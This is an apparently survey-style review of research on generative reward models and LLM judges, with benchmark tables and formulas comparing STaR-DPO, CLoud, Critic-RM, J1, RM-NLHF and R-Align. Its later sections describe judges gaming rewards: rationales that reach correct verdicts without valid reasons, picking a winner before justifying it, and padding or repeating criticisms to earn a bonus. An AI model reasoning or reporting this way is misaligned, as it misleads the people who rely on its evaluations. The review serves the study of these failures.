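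One of the researchers' examples shows what training could change. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", while response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge praised B as more detailed and chose it. STaR-DPO's rationale also began by criticizing A's lack of depth, but then noted that the user had asked for two species and B had named three, and it chose A.

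The scores for generative judges come from majority votes over 32 sampled judgments. Voting raised STaR-DPO's accuracy by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single judgment per pair, the final STaR-DPO model scored 79.2% on RewardBench, barely above the verdict-only model's 78.9%, so the three-point lead depended on sampling many rationales for each pair. A verdict-only model has less to gain from voting, because one pass already provides the probability that its votes would approximate.

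The researchers also trained models on UltraInteract, a dataset of problems in mathematics, coding and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, STaR-DPO scored 90.2%, compared with 68.8% for the untrained judge, but the models that don't reason did better still, at about 94%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which come from another source, STaR-DPO did best, at 87.2%. Training on verdicts alone lowered the judge's score on the same questions from 76.6% to 70.8%. The Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance, which suggests that it had learned cues that were reliable in UltraInteract but misleading elsewhere.

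Voting added 4.6 points on UltraInteract and 4.9 on RewardBench, far less than the 16 points by which STaR-DPO beat the verdict-only model on reasoning questions. That 16-point gap is the best evidence in *Generative Reward Models* that a judge generalizes better when it learns to reason. But on the other parts of RewardBench, the STaR-DPO model trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained judge.

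### Why judges learn from wrong rationales

STaR-SFT uses the same objective that greatly raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but it did not improve the judge on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that guesses between two responses pass the filter half the time, along with their poor rationales. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. A model that only imitates correct judgments may learn the wording they share without learning when each judgment applies. For example, a rationale that finds logical errors in answer 1 and prefers answer 2 can be correct for one pair, and the same rationale with the answers swapped can be correct for the next.

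Ye and colleagues built a judge called Con-J on this idea. For each pair of responses, they sampled eight judgments from Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and matched correct judgments with incorrect ones. Sometimes all eight favored the same response, so they also prompted the model with a hint in favor of each response in turn to get one judgment for each side. They then trained the model with DPO, adding a very small fine-tuning term on the correct judgments. The response pairs came from commercial datasets with human labels: about 120,000 for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code.

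| Qwen2-7B judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuned on correct judgments | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Fine-tuning on correct judgments gained at most two points, while DPO on the contrasting pairs gained between 8 and 22. This agrees with Mahan and colleagues' result, even though the base model, the data and the source of the labels were all different. Con-J also beat the scalar model trained on the same preferences, but only its three-point lead in creative writing was statistically significant. This is unexpected, since written reasoning helps much more with multi-step problems. Ye and colleagues suggest that solutions in mathematics often already contain the reasoning a judge needs, so the judge's own rationale would add little.

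Fine-tuning on successful rationales sometimes works. On UltraInteract, where one response is usually right and the other wrong, STaR-SFT raised Mahan and colleagues' judge from 68.8% to 80.1%, although its RewardBench accuracy fell over the three rounds. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) also used fine-tuning, and removed the need for human labels by making its own training pairs. A language model slightly changes a request and answers the changed version, and that answer becomes the worse response to the original request. For example, a request to explain why the sky is blue might turn into one about sunsets, and a good paragraph about sunsets would be a bad answer to the original question. The judge writes rationales for such pairs, trains on those that reach the known verdict, and repeats the process.

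*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists RewardBench scores for this judge, which is based on Llama 3 70B. The judge scored 83.9% after one round, 86.0% after two and 88.3% in its final version. Between the first round and the final version, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 84.2% on the harder chat questions but fell from 85.7% to 81.0% on safety. The model is almost nine times the size of the one Mahan and colleagues used, and its training pairs are very different, so it isn't clear which difference made fine-tuning effective.

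*GRAM-R²* (2025) extends self-training to pairs of responses that have no labels. Without labels, the model trains on its own judgments and can reinforce its mistakes. STaR lost most of its advantage over prompting when a majority vote of the model's own samples replaced the correct answers. *Self-Taught Evaluators* avoids this problem because the way it builds each pair determines which response should be better.

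### Critiques that feed a score

A reward model can also critique a single response before scoring it, as Ankner and colleagues' CLoud does. CLoud has two output layers on the same network. One generates the critique, and the other computes a reward from the prompt, the response and the critique. Because this reward is an ordinary scalar, CLoud can replace a standard reward model without changing how developers train the policy.

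Training begins with critiques from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which CLoud learns to imitate. CLoud then writes its own critiques of every response in the training data, and these replace the larger model's. In the final stage, training minimizes

−log σ(s(x, y₊, c₊) − s(x, y₋, c₋)) + λ · (critique loss)

Here x is the prompt alone, y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse responses, and c₊ and c₋ are CLoud's critiques of them. The critique loss, weighted by λ, is the usual fine-tuning loss on the text of the critiques. It keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score.

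On RewardBench, CLoud was 4.65 points more accurate than a standard scalar model when both started from Llama 3 8B, and 5.84 points more accurate when both started from Llama 3 70B. Training the score on a larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own lowered average accuracy by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B, which left the 8B model about a point below the standard one. It had learned to score from better critiques than its own, but had only its own at test time.

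Better judgments of pairs led to only slightly better responses. Ankner and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to difficult user requests, and a larger model compared the chosen responses with those of Llama 3.1 70B. CLoud's picks won more often than the standard model's, by 1.84 percentage points with the 8B reward models and 0.89 with the 70B ones.

Part of CLoud's improvement over the standard model could come from its extra training data rather than from writing critiques. Llama 3.1 405B supplied the preference labels for both models, but only CLoud learned from Llama's explanations.

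Yu and colleagues' method, Critic-RM, does not use the larger model. Instead, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The method keeps a preference pair only if the response that annotators preferred has the higher average score. The same model then improves the remaining critiques, either by summarizing several into one or by ranking them and keeping the best two. The first pass over the data trains the reward model only to write critiques. During the second, the weight shifts gradually to predicting the reward, because reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same preferences.

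Yu and colleagues also retrained a standard scalar model and CLoud on the same preference pairs, starting from the same model.

| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | RewardBench | Average over 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar | 86.4% | – |
| CLoud | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5% | 91.0% |

Critic-RM gained 3.2 to 4.1 points over the standard model. (Yu and colleagues report this as 3.7% to 4.7%, relative to the standard model's score.) CLoud gained only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in Ankner and colleagues' original experiment at the same size. That experiment started from a base model without instruction tuning, and its standard reward model was considerably weaker, so critiques had more room to help. Better training seems to give a scalar model much of what critiques would have added.

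Critic-RM also outperformed the standard model on unfamiliar data. CrossEval tests skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use, separately and in combination. The standard model averaged 70.1% on it, while the two versions of Critic-RM averaged 73.0% and 74.7%. The gap was generally larger on tasks that combined two skills.

Averaging over several critiques helped both methods less than voting had helped STaR-DPO. In the original CLoud experiments, averaging improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. On these questions, accuracy rose steadily only for responses of one or two sentences. For longer responses, it fell after about eight critiques. Ankner and colleagues sampled critiques at a lower temperature than Mahan and colleagues did, so the critiques may have been too similar for averaging to cancel out their errors.

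### Verifiers for mathematics

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of judging, because a solution's final answer is right or wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained models to check a proposed solution to a problem step by step in writing, and then answer whether it is correct. The verifier's score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled rationales.

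In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A standard scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle's price, found the discrepancy, and gave an average score of 0.0015.

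For grade-school problems, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales. The researchers gave it a reference solution with the right answer so that it could find errors more easily, and discarded rationales that reached the wrong verdict. A 7B verifier trained on these rationales helped solve 91.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87.8% for one trained on rationales written without the reference solution. The verifiers also learned to write correct solutions, which made them better at checking other solutions.

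The main experiment compared verifiers based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The verifiers all chose among the same candidate solutions, so any difference in the results came from the verifier. On GSM8K, the source of the training problems, the scalar verifier needed 1.2 times as many candidates as the generative verifier to solve as many problems. On MATH, which has much harder competition problems and wasn't used in training, the scalar verifier needed 32 candidates to match the generative verifier's results with five, or 6.4 times as many. As in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, learning to reason helped mainly on unfamiliar problems.

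Zhang and colleagues' headline GSM8K improvement, from 73% to 93.4%, overstates what the rationales contributed, because 73% is the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions, without any verifier. A scalar verifier would have closed much of that gap. Checking fewer candidates also doesn't necessarily take less compute. With 32 rationales for each of five candidates, the generative verifier writes 160 rationales, while the scalar verifier makes 32 short passes and writes nothing.

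### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

DPO trains a model on judgments that an earlier version of it wrote. In 2025 researchers began to train judges with reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new judgments as it improves. *RM-R1*, *Reward Reasoning Model* and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach. *J1* trains its judges with GRPO, which was also used to train DeepSeek-R1.

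Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of responses, none of which needed a human label. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, the worse response was an answer to an altered request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO, so comparing the two judges shows what reinforcement learning added.

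The table includes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on responses whose correctness can be checked. In the JudgeBench figures, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Benchmark | Untrained 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Untrained 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
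|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% | 53.0% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human preference | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped the 8B judge, which beat EvalPlanner on every benchmark. The 70B judge had a smaller advantage, which disappeared on RewardBench. The length of the judges' rationales settled at around 500 tokens during training. The judges often listed criteria, worked out a reference answer and then rechecked the responses against it, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

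STaR-DPO's 81.9% on RewardBench was a strong result for an 8B model in 2024, but by July 2025 J1 had reached 85.7% at that size and two 70B judges had passed 93%. In 2026, the 2024 scores are useful only for comparing models that started from the same point and trained on the same data. RewardBench no longer separates good judges well, while JudgeBench and RM-Bench separate them better. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model trained for general reasoning rather than specifically for judging, scored 68.9% on JudgeBench and 88.6% on RM-Bench, ahead of J1 70B on both.

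The order of the responses still affected judges that reasoned first. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the two responses, the 8B judge trained on both orders of every pair changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE's correctness pairs, down from 44.1% before training. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced the rate to 28.7%. Another version scored each response separately, so order could not affect it, but it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs. It picked the better response in 53.8% of pairs, while the judge rewarded for consistency was right in both orders on 43.9%.

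The evidence for judges that reason is weaker on the human-preference part of PPE. J1's training raised the 70B model's accuracy on correctness by 7.2 points but its agreement with human preferences by only 0.4. Whitehouse and colleagues also list results for two 27B models from DeepSeek, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-BTRM is an ordinary scalar model. DeepSeek-GRM writes critiques and was among the first generative reward models to use reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on more than a million examples of judging. The scalar model scored 68.3% on human preferences and 66.7% on correctness, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 64.7% and 59.8%. Even with 32 samples and another model to weigh them, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 67.2% and 63.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0% on human preferences, slightly below the scalar model, but beat it by almost ten points on correctness.

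## The case that reasons trained only by the verdict become decoration

STaR-DPO and J1 both learned to write reasons from training that checked only the verdict, so the training treated sound and unsound rationales alike if they reached the same verdict. When there are only two possible verdicts, unsound rationales often reach the correct one, which *R-Align* (2026) calls spurious correctness. Critics of outcome-only training therefore expect a judge to learn to write whatever text tends to come before a correct verdict, whether or not it justifies that verdict.

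### Why a choice between two options lets poor reasons through

When they introduced STaR, Zelikman and colleagues wrote that tasks often answered correctly by chance, such as binary decisions, produce many poor rationales. They left open how to filter these out.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges with the same probability of reaching the correct verdict, p(y* | x), earn the same average reward, even if they give completely different reasons when they are right.

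A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of answer options matters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 rationales, half of them sound. The sound ones lead to the correct answer 95% of the time, and the others do so no more often than guessing would.

| Task | Sound rationales kept | Unsound rationales kept | Unsound share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, as in preference judgments | 475 | 250 | 34% |
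| Five options, as in CommonsenseQA | 475 | 100 | 17% |
| A guess succeeds once in 100 tries | 475 | 5 | 1% |

Guessing alone slows improvement but doesn't prevent it, because sound rationales still reach the correct verdict more often and so are more likely to pass the filter. If the judge then wrote sound and unsound rationales in the proportions that passed, the unsound share would fall from 34% to 22% after a second round and to 13% after a third.

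Poor reasons can last much longer when their verdicts are right almost as often as those of careful reasoning. This is likely with human preferences because annotators disagree with one another. Careful reasoning might match the label only 75% of the time, while a habit of praising the more detailed response might match it 70% of the time. If a judge used each approach for half of its rationales, 48% of those that passed the filter would come from the habit. If the habit matched the labels more often than careful reasoning did, training would favor the habit. DPO and GRPO also learn from failures, but they still define failure by the verdict, so they make a careful rationale less likely when its verdict disagrees with the label.

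### Reasons and verdicts in mathematics and in preference judgments

Developers who train models on mathematics can often avoid the problem by removing multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewriting them so that the model has to produce the answer itself. They can't do this when the task is to compare two responses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning in each kind of task.

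The mathematics test used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each model's reasoning against a reference solution. The preference test used held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices in writing. Gemini picked out the core arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves, in the human critique and the model's critique. It then counted how many matched. Two arguments matched if they made the same point about the same response.

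The researchers combined the matches into an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's core arguments that match a human one, and R is the share of the human's core arguments that the model found. A critique counted as flawed if its F1 was 0.5 or lower.

In mathematics, models very rarely reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning. In preference judgments, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 33.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7B version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. In one example, a user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the better response, but writes that both are factually correct and that its pick is better structured. According to the human critique, the other response contains historical errors, such as blaming the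 revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two tasks, because it uses a different standard for each. Mathematical reasoning had to be valid but could differ from the reference solution, while a critique in the preference task had to resemble what one set of annotators wrote. The F1 threshold is also strict. If the human critique identified a fatal error, the grader ignored the human critique's other arguments. A judge that found this error and gave two further core arguments would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be exactly 0.5, so its critique would count as flawed.

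The researchers checked their measure on 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 that they had hand-labeled as correct or incorrect. They compared three ways for a language model to predict these labels: judging the critique directly, comparing it with the whole human critique, or comparing only the core arguments.

| Grading model | Judging directly | Comparing all arguments (F1) | Comparing core arguments (F1) |
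|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Every grader did better when it had a human critique for comparison. Without one, GPT-4o mini judged only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly, far worse than chance. It may have accepted most critiques at face value when most were flawed. For training, the researchers chose GPT-5 mini with core arguments, which was cheaper than Gemini and judged 42 critiques correctly. Because the sample was so small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

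### Rewarding critiques that resemble a person's

Zongqi Wang and colleagues then used this measure as part of the reward. Their method, RM-NLHF, trains a judge with GRPO and gives each output one of four rewards:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is correct and the critique's F1 is 0.5 or lower
- 1 + λ if the verdict is correct and the critique's F1 is above 0.5

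The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a group of four outputs contains one correct verdict with a good critique, one correct verdict with a flawed critique, and two wrong verdicts. The rewards are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.625. The flawed critique is still above average, so training makes it more likely, though less strongly than the good one. If the other three outputs all had good critiques and correct verdicts, the average would be 1.375, and training would make the flawed critique less likely. The bonus therefore has most of its effect once the judge already gets most verdicts right.

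The researchers gave no credit for a good critique with a wrong verdict. When they tried giving such critiques credit, the judge's accuracy fell and, later in training, its critiques stopped improving.

Few preference datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained a substitute called MetaRM. It reads the request, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. The researchers trained it on pairs that have human critiques and used its predictions as the bonus for the rest. They kept training MetaRM alongside the judge because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

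In a trial where half of the pairs had human critiques, using the bonus only on that half gave worse results than leaving it out. The researchers blame conflicting rewards, since critiques of the same quality earned different amounts on different pairs. When MetaRM supplied the bonus for the other half, the judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every pair.

The main experiment used about 164,000 pairs, of which 36,000 had human critiques. The researchers trained a 7B judge with and without the bonus, keeping everything else the same, and tested both versions on seven benchmarks. The bonus improved accuracy on all seven. The researchers report an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores they list for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%. This makes the gain about 1.9 points, not 3.2.

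The two judges differed more in use. Each served as the reward model for training a 7B policy, and four AI judges compared the resulting policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%, and its responses were shorter. The two judges also each had to pick the best of eight solutions to programming problems. The base model solved 77.1% of the problems by itself. Using RM-NLHF to choose raised this to 86.0%, while using the outcome-only judge lowered it to 75.0%. On mathematics, the two judges were only 1.6 points apart.

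On HelpSteer3, the judge trained with the bonus also used more varied language in its critiques, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. It used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than the outcome-only judge, which relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

Judges also learned to earn the bonus without judging better. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote more and more criticisms to cover every human argument, and its benchmark scores fell. When they used F1 and trained longer, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the grading model to check for repetition first.

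### Reasons that get worse during training

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in more detail what outcome-only training does to reasons. They found correct verdicts with poor reasons and called this "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that strategically pretends to share its developers' goals, but their evidence doesn't involve pretence.

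They began by breaking human critiques into short, separate reasons. GPT-5 did this for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, each of which ended up with three to seven reasons. The judge being tested lists five reasons of its own. Another language model then scores how well each of them covers each human reason, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. A program pairs the reasons so that the total score is as high as possible. Each reason can appear in only one pair, so a single vague reason can't get credit for covering several human ones. The judge's agreement with human reasons, which the researchers call rationale consistency, is

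agreement = total score of the pairs / number of human reasons

averaged over all the examples.

One example is a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human annotators preferred response B and had four complaints. Response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 noticed the missing name, the length of A's advertisements and the idea missing from B, so it matched three of the four complaints, for an agreement of 0.75. o3-mini praised B's emoji and clear labels, and gave B credit for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of either response. It matched none of the complaints, so its agreement was 0.

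Across the benchmark, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's agreement with human reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4.

The measure seems stable. Scores from two different matching models were almost perfectly correlated, and the ranking of the judges stayed similar on a second benchmark of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. This consistency doesn't show that a judge with a low score reasons badly.

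The researchers then used GRPO to train judges on HelpSteer3 in two ways. One judge received the outcome reward alone. For the other, they multiplied the outcome reward by a reward for its reasons:

reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The rationale reward is average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, the program calculates what fraction of the reasons up to and including that one match. It adds these fractions and divides by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

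With this product, a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF would still give that correct verdict a reward of 1.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Agreement with human reasons, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
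| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Outcome-only training reduced agreement with human reasons on both benchmarks. The judge's reasons shifted from specific evidence, such as the location of an error, to vague criticism and general statements such as "Response B is more detailed". One-sided praise rose from about one reason in six to more than three in five. The researchers suggest the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it.

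Both judges earned almost the same outcome reward during training, so their verdicts didn't show that the quality of their reasons was diverging. The researchers think the outcome-only judge stopped checking details because checking took effort and hardly affected its reward. This fits the calculation in which the filter barely distinguished careful rationales from habitual ones because both matched the labels at similar rates.

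Grading the reasons produced a large improvement on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. In creative writing, agreement rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Outside the training data, the combined reward mostly prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused and added little to what the judge could already do.

### From better reasons to better verdicts

After improving the judges' reasons, Binghai Wang and colleagues found that the verdicts also improved on two benchmarks the judges hadn't trained on. If the reasons were only decoration, improving them might have left the verdicts unchanged.

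| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Both rewards | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Both rewards | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains were two to three points on RM-Bench and six to nine on JudgeBench. They were fairly consistent in coding, but less so elsewhere. In mathematics on JudgeBench, for example, the smaller judge improved from 78.6% to 91.1%, while the larger one stayed at 82.1%.

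The researchers also trained policies with the two 30B judges and tested them on Arena Hard v2. On difficult requests, the policy trained with the outcome-only judge scored 19.1% (confidence interval 17.5% to 20.9%), and the policy trained with the other judge scored 21.2% (19.6% to 23.4%). These intervals overlap, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer in creative writing, where the policy trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0% (60.3% to 63.6%) and the other scored 69.1% (67.5% to 71.0%). The researchers suggest this is because creative requests often include constraints, such as required elements or word limits, which a judge can easily overlook if only its verdict matters.

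The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A judge can therefore learn to write reasons that match a person's without using them to reach its verdict, so the researchers kept both rewards.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller benefits. They trained judges with both methods as baselines for their own method, and compared them with an outcome-only judge. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The last column gives the Arena Hard creative-writing score of a policy trained with the Gemma judge.

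| Training method | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma 3 12B judge | Policy, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.9% | 67.4% | 19.2% |
| Matching separate reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% | 18.9% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% | 19.7% |

Neither method clearly beat outcome-only training. On two further tests of the policies, the three methods were within 0.6 points of one another. The reason-matching method was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques, so it could train on only 12,000 pairs, while the other two used 60,000. Coming close to the outcome-only judge with a fifth of the data may even count in its favor. RM-NLHF had no such disadvantage, but it gained 0.3 points with one judge and lost 0.2 with the other.

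Li and colleagues used different base models and trained only small sets of added weights, so their results don't refute the original ones. But they suggest that the improvement in verdicts depends heavily on the training setup.

### Unusual reasons can still decide the verdict

Low agreement with human reasons doesn't show that a judge's reasons are unsound. As Sun and colleagues point out, a rationale can differ from a reference explanation and still be valid, or resemble one and still rely on false claims. In one of Binghai Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the moves of a character in a fighting game set in *Streets of Rage*. The three human complaints are that Response B calls the setting "streets of anger", formats its lists inconsistently and leaves out a section on unique abilities. After outcome-only training, the judge instead pointed out that B had written "novelists"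 where it meant a list of moves, and had misspelled the character's name. Both criticisms are true and specific, but the judge's agreement score was 0.

The scores also depend on how the researchers prepared the human reasons. They told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors, so a judge that gives a good reason for liking the better response usually gets no credit for it. This may explain part of the decline, since outcome-only training made praise much more common, but not all of it, because the judge also became vaguer. The researchers don't report how well one annotator's reasons match another's, so it is hard to say whether the best models' score of 0.4 is low.

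Both studies also grade only the reasons that the judge presents with its verdict. In RM-NLHF, the judge first writes a long chain of reasoning and then a brief critique that summarizes it, and the reward covers only the critique. A judge that reasoned carefully but summarized badly would therefore get a poor score for its reasons.

An unsound reason can still affect the verdict, so it isn't necessarily decoration. If o3-mini chose response B because of the heading "Under 100 Characters", its reason was poor but faithful, since it determined the verdict. Conversely, a judge trained to match human reasons might pick a winner by length and then list the faults a person would have found. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own work, which grades reasons without human references, has the same limit, because better reasons don't establish that the judge used them to decide.

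The rise in one-sided praise is the closest these studies come to showing that reasons become decoration, since a judge that had already settled on a verdict would praise its choice without comparing the responses. But a judge could also write that a response is detailed and then choose it for that reason. We can only distinguish the two cases by changing the reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes.

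## The case for grading the reasons as well as the verdict

If a judge trained only on verdicts drifts towards vague reasons, one remedy is to grade the reasons too. Advocates of rationale supervision expect a judge that has to find the real difference between two responses to choose better as well, and to leave fewer shortcuts for a policy trained on its verdicts to exploit. The two methods that compared a judge's reasons with human critiques gave uneven results, and both need critiques that few datasets contain. Zongqi Wang and colleagues suggest that human critiques may not be necessary, but leave the question open. Other researchers in 2026 compared reasons with explanations written by a model, checked a judge's criteria one at a time, or audited the argument without any reference explanation.

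### Matching a reference explanation

In one example from *R-Align*, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathizes and lists advice, while response B describes the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because A's bulleted list is easier to scan. In the reference explanation, A is better because of its empathy.

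Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, grades each rationale against a reference like this one. It picks out the factors that decided the comparison and checks whether the rationale names them. A rationale that just calls one response more detailed fails. The researchers then calculate three scores:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all pairs

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failing rationale / correct verdicts

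fidelity = correct verdicts with a passing rationale / all pairs

Fidelity therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, the open model Qwen3-14B gives the correct verdict for 74.1% of pairs. A failing rationale accompanies 40.0% of those correct verdicts, so the model's fidelity is 44.5%. Despite its name, this score measures agreement with a reference, not whether the rationale is faithful.

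The training reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. Gemini was too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to grade the rationales. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 with this reward and two with the outcome reward alone, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives accuracy followed by spurious correctness. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench.

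| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% / 45.8% | 82.7% / 24.6% | 62.2% / 45.2% |
| 8B, outcome only | 72.9% / 44.6% | 89.2% / 25.9% | 63.7% / 47.4% |
| 8B, *R-Align* | 73.1% / 34.6% | 89.8% / 21.7% | 63.6% / 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% / 40.0% | 87.9% / 20.1% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| 14B, outcome only | 75.5% / 46.9% | 88.1% / 29.0% | 65.7% / 45.7% |
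| 14B, *R-Align* | 76.3% / 29.2% | 92.0% / 14.6% | 65.7% / 26.9% |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks, but its spurious correctness rose by seven to nine points, and its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The smaller judge became 6.5 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, while its spurious correctness changed by only one or two points on each benchmark. It fell slightly on HelpSteer3, so outcome-only training doesn't always damage reasons. Grading the reasons lowered spurious correctness in all six comparisons with outcome-only training, but clearly changed accuracy in only one, the larger judge on RewardBench 2.

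The researchers also tested models they had not trained, and they conclude that spurious correctness declines as models become more capable and when models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 fits this pattern, since thinking lowered its rate on HelpSteer3 from 20.5% to 11.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception. With thinking turned on, its spurious correctness rose from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, from 13.9% to 18.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 24.0% to 26.2% on PPE, even though its accuracy also rose on all three. GPT-OSS-120B is another exception. It was about as accurate as the leading models on HelpSteer3, but 37.9% of its correct verdicts had failing rationales.

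### One verdict, several good reasons

Suppose a response contains a factual error and exceeds a word limit, and either fault alone would make it lose. The reference mentions only the error. A judge that cites the error half the time and the word limit the other half always has a good reason for its verdict, but its spurious correctness is 50%. Training on the *R-Align* reward would teach it to stop mentioning the word limit.

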